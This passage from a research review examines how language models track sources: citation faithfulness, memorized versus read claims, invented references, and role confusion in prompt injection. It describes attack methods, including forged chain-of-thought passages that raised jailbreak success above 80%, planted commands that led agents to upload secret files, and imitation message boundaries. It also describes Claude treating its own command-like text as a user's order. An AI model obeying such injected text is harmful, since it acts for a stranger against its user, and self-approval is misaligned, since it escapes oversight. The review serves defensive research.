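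When the model had already cited a document for another statement, it cited that document again in 79% to 90% of cases after planting and in 100% of control cases without planting. The high rate after planting is therefore not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. The same may be true of the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents. For uncited documents, the control rate was zero, so the planted words alone accounted for the changes. In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 145 of 1,123 citations (13%) moved to the altered document. In a set based on other web pages, only 2.9% did.

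Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, but their test shows only that a few matching words can redirect a citation without changing the answer. Choosing an answer and choosing a citation must therefore be partly separate processes. The model had cited the article about Ledger before the researchers planted those words, and it may well have used that article. The researchers also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its answer.

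They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was three percentage points worse on the set of web pages. The researchers would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. Training for correct answers therefore did not improve source tracking by much, at least when the researchers supplied the documents and the agents could not search.

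van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the citing process inside Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, and copied activations from one run into the other. Early layers seemed to mark "Uganda" in the question if the document also mentioned it. Copying the activations at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer itself mattered less, though one would expect them to be central if the model cited a document because it had used it.

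A 20% increase in the output of the components involved in choosing citations restored more than 90% of missing citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, the share of answers with exactly the right citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, and the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. This is one of the few results in which better citing came with better answers. But the components may do more than choose citations, so increasing their output could have made the model use the documents more in general.

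*FACTUM* (2026) found that strong activity in the feed-forward layers, which it treats as a sign of stored knowledge, accompanied correct citations rather than false ones. This is a reason for caution about trying to reduce false citations by making models rely less on their memory.

### Cited claims that came from memory

Planting tests whether a citation moves, but not whether the answer came from memory. To test for memory, in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, typically a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the supplied passages. They replaced it in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted an answer with the false value as read from the passages and one with the original value as recalled from memory, as Tighidet and colleagues did in their experiment with Elvis Presley's citizenship.

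Their first version left the titles unchanged, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the heading instead of recalling it. Changing the titles too cut the measured rate of recall roughly in half.

After this correction, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the researchers could classify came from memory. The rate was lowest for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and highest for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of recalled claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims the models had read, so a reader could not have told the two kinds apart by checking for a citation.

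These rates depend on how implausible the false year is. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights relied on memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was off by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. The test therefore measures which source a model follows when its memory and the passages conflict, not how often it answers from memory when they agree.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also gave both the value in the passage and the one it had memorized, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The researchers had not planned for these answers, which kept the two sources separate and showed the reader the conflict. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once, and the three smaller ones never did.

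#### Why checking for support is not enough

Developers often check citations with a separate model that tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. In ordinary use this cannot catch a post-rationalized citation, because the passage does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such a checker was no better than chance at separating recalled claims from read ones, and they give the same explanation. But they had removed the true value from the passages, so a recalled claim contradicted the passage it cited, and a good checker should have flagged it. The result is therefore evidence of a weak checker as well as a weakness in the method.

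They then compared ten ways of detecting recalled claims. Removing passages, as ContextCite does, worked poorly. ContextCite scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, perhaps because a model that loses one passage can still get the same value from another passage or from memory. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

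Even these methods mostly detected which information the model had stored rather than which information it used. Without any passages, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights could produce the original value for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Abbas and colleagues did not test the probes that Boer and colleagues trained to distinguish reading from recall. Those probes use internal activations, which might reveal more than the output probabilities do.

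Warning readers about suspect citations is worthwhile only if enough of the warnings are correct. If missing a recalled claim is c times as bad as giving a false warning, the share of correct warnings has to exceed

1 / (1 + c)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed claim, warnings help only when more than half of them are right, and 45% of the best detector's warnings were. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to a quarter. With that weighting, warnings reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model but by less than 8% for each of the others.

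### Why the weights keep no list of sources

For text in the context, there is at least a document to remove or change. Stored knowledge has no such document, because of how pretraining works. The model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training software adjusts its weights to reduce the error L:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L measures how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The next batch changes the same weights again, and only the final values remain. Nobody can work out the separate adjustments from those values, just as nobody can work out the items on a bill from its total.

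Pretraining also does little to teach a model where its text comes from, because a document's origin helps predict the next token only if the origin affects or appears in the text. Developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence, which makes sources even harder to learn. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained this way linked a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents, so they had to block attention between documents.

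### Teaching documents with their names

Khalifa and colleagues wanted a model to learn the source of each fact as it learned the fact. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on these documents. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

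When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model learned to produce it after the whole document but not after a single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was correct for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. However, the repetition added about 80% more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

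The model also answered more questions correctly, 88.8% compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. This appears to fit the thesis, and the researchers suggest that learning sources tied the model more closely to its training text. That explanation is doubtful because, when they used random numbers as identifiers, the model got 95.9% of answers right but only 39.8% of sources. If learning sources had improved the answers, the model that identified fewer sources should not have answered better. Every question also had an answer in the training documents, so the experiment could not show whether the model would invent a birthday for someone who did not appear in them.

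Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the method on real text and found that adding titles to documents was not enough, so they had another model write questions and answers about the documents. Some questions gave a title and asked for facts, and others required an answer that named the titles of the documents its facts came from. They call this active indexing, and they call adding titles alone passive indexing. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct.

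| Documents | Correct answers, passive | Correct answers, active | Citation precision, passive | Citation precision, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21.5 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 14.5 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 65.7 | 66.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 24.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Answers and citations both improved, but their gains did not always match. On scientific papers, citation precision rose by 30 points, while correct answers rose by only one. On Wikipedia, answers improved almost as much as citations. Huang and colleagues attribute the better answers to the varied wording of the facts. The extra text was also about seven times as long as the original documents, so knowledge of sources may have contributed nothing to the better answers.

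The researchers also found that a model can learn a document's title without being able to use it. Training for longer on the same documents raised the share of complete documents the model could name from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the model scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

In both experiments, software restricted the models to identifiers or titles that existed, so they could cite the wrong document but could not make one up. This restriction is useful in practice, but because of it, neither experiment shows whether a model that has learned its sources becomes less likely to invent them.

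### Searching the training data from outside

Another approach leaves the model alone and searches its training text for the words it produced. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a tool at the Allen Institute for AI to search trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it handles an answer about the singer Celine Dion:

1. It splits the answer into tokens.
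2. Starting from each new word, it finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the data.
3. It adjusts the ends of each run so as not to cut words in half.
4. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones.

One of the runs it found was "performing at a young age and gained". The same words could appear in biographies of many other singers, so a match does not show that the model learned about Dion from that document. A false sentence could also be made up entirely of phrases that occur somewhere in the data.

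Exact matching also fails when the model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did.

Fact tracing is more ambitious because it tries to find the training examples that caused a model to state a fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark for this. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and select the facts it gets right only after fine-tuning. A tracing method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. Even this benchmark uses supporting text as a proxy for the cause, because it counts every abstract that states the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact from it.

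These tools can help a person check an answer, but they do not change what the model tracks, so they cannot show whether better tracking would make it fabricate less.

### Invented references

Early chatbots without search made up a large share of their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarizes a study by Walters and Wilder, who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented references combined real researchers' names with made-up titles, evidently because the models had learned who writes about a subject and filled in the rest.

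Search should make this unnecessary, because a model can copy an address from its results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links in answers from ten systems with search. They looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as outdated if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. A dead link to a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. The table shows percentages of all links for six of the systems.

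| System | Invented | Outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3 | 5.2 |

The outdated links are reassuring because a model is unlikely to produce the address of a once-real page by chance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had no outdated links, so all their dead links appear to be invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems combine patterns from the pages they retrieve into plausible new addresses. If so, these systems treat addresses they composed as addresses they found, as premise 4 describes.

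On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, the share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nurse would have reason to worry, because Claude's rate was 17.4% in healthcare, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. These models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026. Comparing these figures with Walters and Wilder's cannot show how much search helps, because Walters and Wilder counted bibliographic references rather than links and tested different models.

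Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, about a fifth of the final links remained unclear, mostly because websites blocked the check. The tool tested only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the claim beside it, so a model could pass by replacing an invented link with a real but irrelevant one. The researchers found fewer invented references but did not measure invented facts.

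The tool also helped only models that acted on its results. The smaller GPT-5-nano still had 7.5% dead links. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds of correction.

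## How models work out who is speaking

Facts in a model's weights have no source labels, but all text in a chat sits under a role tag. A model could find the role of any sentence by looking back to the last genuine tag. If it did this reliably, it would treat a command hidden in a web page as tool output, whatever its wording. But Ye and colleagues argue, in their theory of role confusion, that models mostly infer a passage's role from how it sounds, so a passage that sounds like a trusted role gains that role's authority.

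The theory also explains why a model that misjudges the speaker would then obey, a question that research on human memory does not answer. Training teaches models to carry out users' requests and to act on their own conclusions without working them out again. A model that mistakes a stranger's sentence for the user's is therefore behaving normally when it obeys.

A model can also resist an injection without knowing who wrote it. If its training included many attempts to steal password files, it may refuse to upload such a file for anyone. Ye and colleagues think current defences work largely by recognizing familiar attacks. They point to models from late 2025 that scored almost perfectly on standard injection tests, yet failed nearly every time against human testers who kept rephrasing their attacks. A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it misidentified the speaker or identified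 the speaker correctly and obeyed anyway, so the researchers looked at activations.

### Building a role probe

Ye and colleagues took 250 excerpts of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every excerpt in each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave them 1,250 sequences for each model. They recorded the activations h at every token of the excerpts, leaving out the tags themselves, and trained a probe to name the surrounding tag. The probe gives each role r a probability:

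P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ exp(w_k·h + b_k)

The sum runs over all roles k, so the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the others "Userness", "Toolness" and so on. Plainer names are the reasoning score, the user score and the tool score.

Because the same words appeared under every tag, the probe could not learn from style, but it could still learn from position. Many models write their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final reply always follows a block of reasoning, and a probe might just measure the distance from that block. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length before the text in the assistant's role, and matching filler at the start of the other sequences. They accepted a probe only if it worked on both new web text and real conversations, which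 were not in its training data.

### Removing and changing the tags

They first examined a short exchange about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. They ran it through the model three times, once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average score, in percent, that each kind of text received for its original role.

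| Tags | Reasoning text | User's text | Assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 74 | 96 |
| None | 83 | 75 | 92 |
| Everything tagged as user | 85 | 82 | 92 |

The reasoning text scored almost the same after the tags were removed, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. In the third version, where everything was tagged "user", this text had a user score of only 2%. Something in its wording evidently changed the activations in the same way as a reasoning tag.

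Agents face the reverse case, where text with a tool tag sounds like a user wrote it. The researchers reproduced this with 200 real conversations and four models.

| Model | User score under user tag | User score under tool tag | Tool score under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

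The tag is a weak cue to who is speaking. The middle column ranges from 76% to 88%, whereas it would be close to 0 if models relied on tags alone. Models don't ignore the tags, though, since changing them lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points in every model.

Position was the stronger cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a system score close to 100%, which fell as the text went on. When the researchers placed the model's standard system prompt 100 tokens into the sequence, with its correct tag, its system score was 5%. They suggest this is why long system prompts become less effective, although they tested only one model.

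### Forged reasoning

If the theory is right, an attacker should gain most by imitating the role a model trusts most, which is arguably its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues added passages to the user's message that imitated a model's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They tested 313 requests on six OpenAI models. The forged reasoning raised attack success rates from between 0% and 4% to above 80% for three of the models, and to between 17% and 52% for the other three, all versions of GPT-5.

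The same technique worked on agents that were summarizing a web page. An ordinary planted command to upload a secret file succeeded at most 2% of the time, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the success rate to 56–70% for all the models.

To test whether the forged passages worked because they were persuasive, the researchers replaced the justifications with absurd ones that had nothing to do with safety. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the plausible ones, so the models were apparently not weighing the argument.

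Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite each forged passage in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but changing the style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the average reasoning score also fell, from 79% for the original forgeries, which was higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, to 29% for the rewritten ones. The rewritten passages had a user score of 63%. In their summary of the research, Ye and colleagues report that replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning cut success by 19%.

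#### Predicting which attacks succeed

The probe scores the attack before the model writes anything, so the score can be used to predict whether the attack will succeed. The researchers grouped 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b by the reasoning score of the forged text. The success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest.

This trend is less informative than it looks. Half of the 626 passages were the original forgeries and half were the rewritten ones, and the scores mostly separate these two groups, which the researchers already knew differed in success. Charles Ye, the paper's first author, posting as charlescye, concedes in a forum reply that the score predicts poorly among passages of the same style.

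The experiment with ordinary injections is cleaner because the researchers kept the planted command identical and changed only the text around it. They wrote 212 framings. Some attributed the command to the user, some to a tool or the assistant, and some made no claim about its source. In each of 1,000 trials, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b read the command in one of ten Wikipedia pages. The user score, averaged over the command's tokens, depended heavily on the framing. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. An attacker could therefore influence which role the model perceived just by stating that role.

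In the group with the lowest user scores, 2% of attacks succeeded, and in the highest group 70% did. The framings that named the user might simply have been better attacks for some other reason, so the researchers fitted a formula that separates the score from the claim:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84 (if the framing names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

U is the user score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Among framings that make the same claim, raising U by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The score therefore helps predict the outcome even when the claim is the same.

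Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something in its own reply that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real command in later turns. An agent that did this could in effect approve its own actions. The mistake resembles the one in the word-pair experiments, where most models could hardly tell their own words from supplied ones after a delay. In Claude's case, the text's command-like style probably adds to the problem.

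By mid-2026, the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues think they do so by discounting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, these models still identify the source of a text by its style, but more strictly.

### Content and apparent structure

Style is only one of the cues that models use, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), which divides the cues into content and structure. Content is what a message is about and how it sounds. Structure is the formatting around the message, which shows where it begins and whose it is.

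The reserved token at the start of each message is the only safe structural cue, because outsiders cannot produce it. A model that also responds to other text resembling a message boundary, such as characters typed to look like the token, can mistake part of a web page for a new message from the user.

#### The "who said what" test

To find out which cues models rely on, Edelman and colleagues gave them a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". A model that followed the reserved tokens would always be right.

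The researchers made two kinds of misleading conversation. To make the content misleading, they merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one, so that a user's words, for instance, might appear inside a tool result with no boundary around them. To make the structure misleading, they inserted imitation boundaries and filled every message with random web text, so that the content gave no hint of the speaker.

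The models differed a good deal. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation boundaries did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with content than with structure. The answers also depended on how the researchers worded the question, so the results are better evidence that models mix cues than of how much weight each model gives to content or structure. Still, Gemini 3.6 Flash's result shows that style does not dominate in every model, although the four models that Ye and colleagues probed might suggest it does.

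#### Attacks that use both cues

An attack that imitates both a user's manner and the boundaries of a message should fool models of either kind. Edelman and colleagues tested such an attack on workspace tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. Models may refuse a harmful task no matter who asks, so they first measured how often the models carried out each task when the real user requested it. They then planted the same tasks in tool output.

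| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when planted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Whether a request came from the user or a stranger made little difference for four of the six models. Claude Opus 5's ratio above 100% is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that the model really prefers injected requests.

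The raw success rates are misleading without a comparison to the user's own requests. Claude Opus 5 followed fewer than a third of the planted requests, but it also refused most of these requests when they came from the user. It was cautious about the tasks, and their source seems to have made no difference, so the low rate should not be read as resistance to injection.

These ratios assume a fairly powerful attacker who can put any characters into a tool's output. Many real tools alter some characters. AgentDojo's usual output format does this, and with it the attack did not succeed against Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still followed planted requests 87% as often as genuine ones. The ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Claude Opus 5 when the tools used a different common format and the attacker had to work within its rules. The choice of format can therefore affect whether a model is protected.

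In a second set of tasks, the researchers drew the user's requests and the attacker's requests from the same pool. Neither was more suspicious than the other, so a model could not rely on recognizing an attack. Five of the six models they tested followed the planted request at least 98% of the time, and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed it 72.5% of the time.

#### Labels against real roles

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that a label written in plain text can outweigh a genuine role. The researchers gave 14 open models conflicting instructions from up to five sources, including the company running the agent, its user and a tool. They kept the wording of the instructions the same while changing their position, role and label. In one comparison, a company policy with a label naming its source came first in the conversation, either in the real system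 message or in an ordinary user message. For tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, models followed the policy in fewer conflicts when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

Message boundaries still affected which instruction the models followed, though not in the way the instruction hierarchy intends. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, this fell to between 23% and 63%. The study measured only behaviour, so a model may have identified the system role correctly but given it too little weight.

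### Why training leaves the shortcut in place

Edelman and colleagues point out that a very simple network could find the true role of every message by locating the last reserved marker and reading the role name after it. Models that can write software should be able to do this. They don't, probably because ordinary training gives them no need to.

In ordinary conversations, the style of a text nearly always matches its tag. For example, text under the user tag sounds like a user. A model that learns to recognize either the tag or the style will therefore predict the role correctly, so its accuracy in training cannot show which one it has learned.

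A small invented example makes this precise. Suppose a model has to decide whether a passage comes from the user or from a tool. Let T be +1 if the tag says "user", −1 if it says "tool" and 0 if there is no tag, and let S be +1 if the passage sounds like a user and −1 if it sounds like a tool. The model adds the two cues with weights a and b:

log(P(user) / P(tool)) = aT + bS

During training, T and S are always equal, so the right-hand side is (a + b)T and only the sum of the weights affects the model's predictions. If the sum is 4, the model gives the correct role a probability of 98%, however the weight is divided between the cues. The table shows what three such models would do with a passage that sounds like a user.

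| Weight of tag (a) | Weight of style (b) | P(user), user tag | P(user), no tag | P(user), tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 62% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 98% | 97% | 95% |

In the last row, the tool tag contributes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 and the style contributes 3.5 × 1 = 3.5. The total log-odds is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. This model uses the tag, but the tag has far too little weight to outweigh the style. Its three probabilities barely differ, much like the scores of 85%, 83% and 85% for the reasoning text in the tomato conversation. All three models would do equally well on ordinary chats, but only the first would be safe to use on the web.

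There are at least two reasons to expect real models to end up near the last row. One is that models train on enormous amounts of text before they see their first reserved role tag, and in that text, style is often the best evidence of who is speaking. charlescye suspects that models learn most of their role behaviour at this stage, which would make it hard to override later.

The other reason is that evidence from style builds up. Edelman and colleagues give each word x a score,

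ℓ(x) = log(D_u(x) / D_t(x))

where D_u(x) is how often the word appears in users' messages and D_t(x) is how often it appears in tool output. If the words were independent, their scores would simply add up. A request of 14 words that each score 0.25 would reach 3.5, enough to outweigh a tag worth 0.5. Forged reasoning shows something like this in gpt-oss-20b, where its reasoning score starts low and climbs as the model reads on.

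The example also suggests training on passages in which the tag and the style disagree and the model has to answer according to the tag. The second and third models in the table will make errors on these passages, and training will shift weight towards the tag. This helps only with cues that disagree with the tag in training.

#### A toy model that swaps one shortcut for another

Edelman and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by training a tiny language model, with two layers, on artificial conversations. Users and tools drew their words from different distributions, and the model had to give one kind of reply to a user and another kind to a tool. Training had three stages:

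1. The model learned from conversations of which 90% had no boundaries at all and 10% had boundaries made of ordinary tokens.
2. It learned from conversations with reserved boundary tokens, in which content and structure always agreed.
3. It learned from a mixture in which half of the conversations contained messages with the other speaker's words, and the correct reply followed the true role.

After the second stage, the model was almost perfect on normal conversations. Misleading words fooled it, though imitation boundaries alone did not, and it attended mostly to nearby words and hardly at all to the boundaries. After the third stage, misleading words no longer fooled the model, but imitation boundaries did, because it now attended to role names after a boundary without distinguishing the reserved boundaries from the imitations it had seen in the first stage. An attack that combined both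 cues worked nearly as well after the third stage as before it.

The second and third stages allowed a different shortcut, which was to trust every boundary. All the boundaries in those stages were genuine, so this rule gives the same answers as one that trusts only reserved boundaries. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of this kind can implement either rule, or the rule based on words, but they do not prove that training will produce the wrong one.

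#### The same pattern in a larger model

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on the "who said what" test. One version was trained on misleading content and another on imitation boundaries. The table shows how often each version named the role correctly on attacks that were not in its training data.

| Version | Normal text | Misleading content | Imitation of Qwen's own boundaries | Other imitation boundaries |
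|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on misleading content | 100% | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Trained on imitation boundaries | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Training carried over well within each kind of attack, so the model did more than memorize its training examples. The version trained on imitation boundaries handled formats it had never seen, including an imitation of its own format. But it learned almost nothing about the other kind of attack. A model that had learned to follow the reserved token would have passed the tests in every column. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, an earlier study of role training, also raised the worry that defences may teach models to recognize known triggers rather than to tell roles apart.

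### Whether the models really mistake the speaker

Most of these experiments show that a model's answers or activations change with misleading cues. A result counts as role confusion only if the model also obeys the injection because it has misidentified the speaker.

Edelman and colleagues asked models, across a range of settings, who had sent each part of a tool message. The models misattributed a part if and only if it came from an injection that had fooled them. In 1,000 normal conversations, neither Qwen3.5-27B nor Gemma 4 31B attributed any tool output to the wrong source. In 1,000 conversations with a successful kind of injection, both models misattributed part of the tool output every time.

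The match between misattribution and obedience counts against the idea that models recognize a third party's command and follow it because it looks helpful. If they did, they should still have named its source correctly. The match doesn't prove that the misattribution caused the obedience, since the same misleading text could have produced both.

A model's own report of where text came from is also easy to corrupt. When the attacker added an instruction to say that everything came from a tool, Gemma misattributed none of the injected passages and Qwen misattributed only 25%, although the injections still fooled both models. Gemma's answers were correct only because it followed the attacker's instruction.

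#### What a role probe can miss

Edelman and colleagues also built their own version of Ye and colleagues' role probes. They tried more than 100 configurations for each of two models, but the best detected injections much less reliably than a probe they designed themselves. They trained that probe on whole multi-turn conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens. It detected more than 99% of successful injections with no false alarms, and it also detected those that had corrupted the models' own reports.

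The comparison casts some doubt on the exact percentages from the earlier probes, which were trained on single messages and so had no examples of one speaker following another. But it supports the main finding that style and genuine role tags affect the activations in similar ways. The new probe was trained on text with no style or meaning, yet, like the earlier probes, it responded when a passage in a tool result sounded like a user.

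Despite both results, the activations may still contain the true role. A probe measures one direction for each role, and the model may record the tag along another. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that tags and style may share only part of their representation. A probe trained on passages whose style contradicts their tag could test for a separate record of the tag. If it found one, the fault would lie in how the model uses the source, not how it represents it.

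#### Tests with matched controls

Some probes that seemed to detect injections turned out to detect something simpler, such as a prompt's length or position. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) guarded against one such error by putting 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts into the same template. They compared five methods on a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and reported results separately for successful and failed attacks. The table shows scores for three of the methods, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless texts.

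| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained to spot injections | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention to untrusted text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role probe was better at separating successful attacks than failed ones, as the theory predicts. The probe trained to spot injections was better at separating failed attacks, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy both to notice and to refuse. Noticing an attack and being fooled by it thus leave different traces in the model. But the best indicator of success was how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task to the untrusted text, a measure that does not involve roles.

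The test only partly measures role confusion. Gupta and Tembey placed the untrusted text inside a user message and measured its system score, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured the user score of text in tool output. The system score is an awkward choice because in gpt-oss-20b it depended mainly on position, so differences in text length could affect it even within a fixed template.

The researchers also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, and kept only the versions that succeeded. This wording could raise the system score by itself. The stronger versions make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen but 234 of the 569 on Gemma, so the Qwen result is more convincing. Qwen also shows the larger gap between successful and failed attacks.

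#### Cause and correlation

The most direct way to show that role confusion causes obedience would be to change the perceived role inside the model and see whether it obeys more or less often. charlescye reports that early attempts to do this by steering models along the probes' directions looked promising but proved unreliable, and explains that these directions measure the effects of role perception but do not control it.

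Steering can also give a false positive. *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between system and user instructions, found that steering changed which instruction a model followed regardless of role, and that even random directions increased compliance. A steering experiment on role confusion would need random directions as a control.

charlescye relies on an argument from economics instead of steering. Economists often cannot control a suspected cause directly, so they look for something that changes it from outside and should affect the outcome in no other way. Here the outside change is the framing around the planted command, which altered the user score and the success rate together while the command stayed the same. Any other explanation would need a hidden factor that responds to genuine role tags, responds to claims about the speaker, and makes the model more likely to obey. According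 to charlescye, a factor with all three properties would be role perception itself or a component of it.

The weak point is the assumption that framing affects obedience only through the perceived speaker. A line announcing a user's message also makes the command stand out from the page and look more like something to act on. Genuine user tags may have this effect too, since users' messages usually contain requests. The hidden factor could therefore be whether the text seems to be an instruction, rather than whether it seems to come from the user. This difference matters for the source-tracking thesis, even if being an instruction is counted as part of the user role, because a model can register that a sentence is an instruction without representing anything about who wrote it.

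The best-supported claim is that models judge roles by cues an attacker can imitate. Several independent experiments on open and closed models support it with evidence from activations, answers about who said what, and behaviour. The matched self-reports and the fixed-command experiment also give good support to the further claim that injections succeed because models misjudge roles, but this may not hold for every model or attack. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a readable internal signal of the conflict between system and user in models that still sided with the user.

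## Models that register the source and obey anyway

When an agent asked to summarise an email obeys a command in it to delete a database, the agent may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have registered that the command came from the email and obeyed anyway. The experiments on role confusion favour the first explanation, but several studies from 2026 found signs of the attack in the activations, and sometimes in the written reasoning, of models that obeyed it.

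The thesis depends on whether a model that obeys an injected command has registered where the command came from. According to Premise 5, many injections succeed because a model treats a stranger's text as if it came from someone with authority. If a model correctly identifies a command as a stranger's and still obeys it, the model has either failed to use that information or misjudged how much authority strangers have, and training it to recognize sources better would help little.

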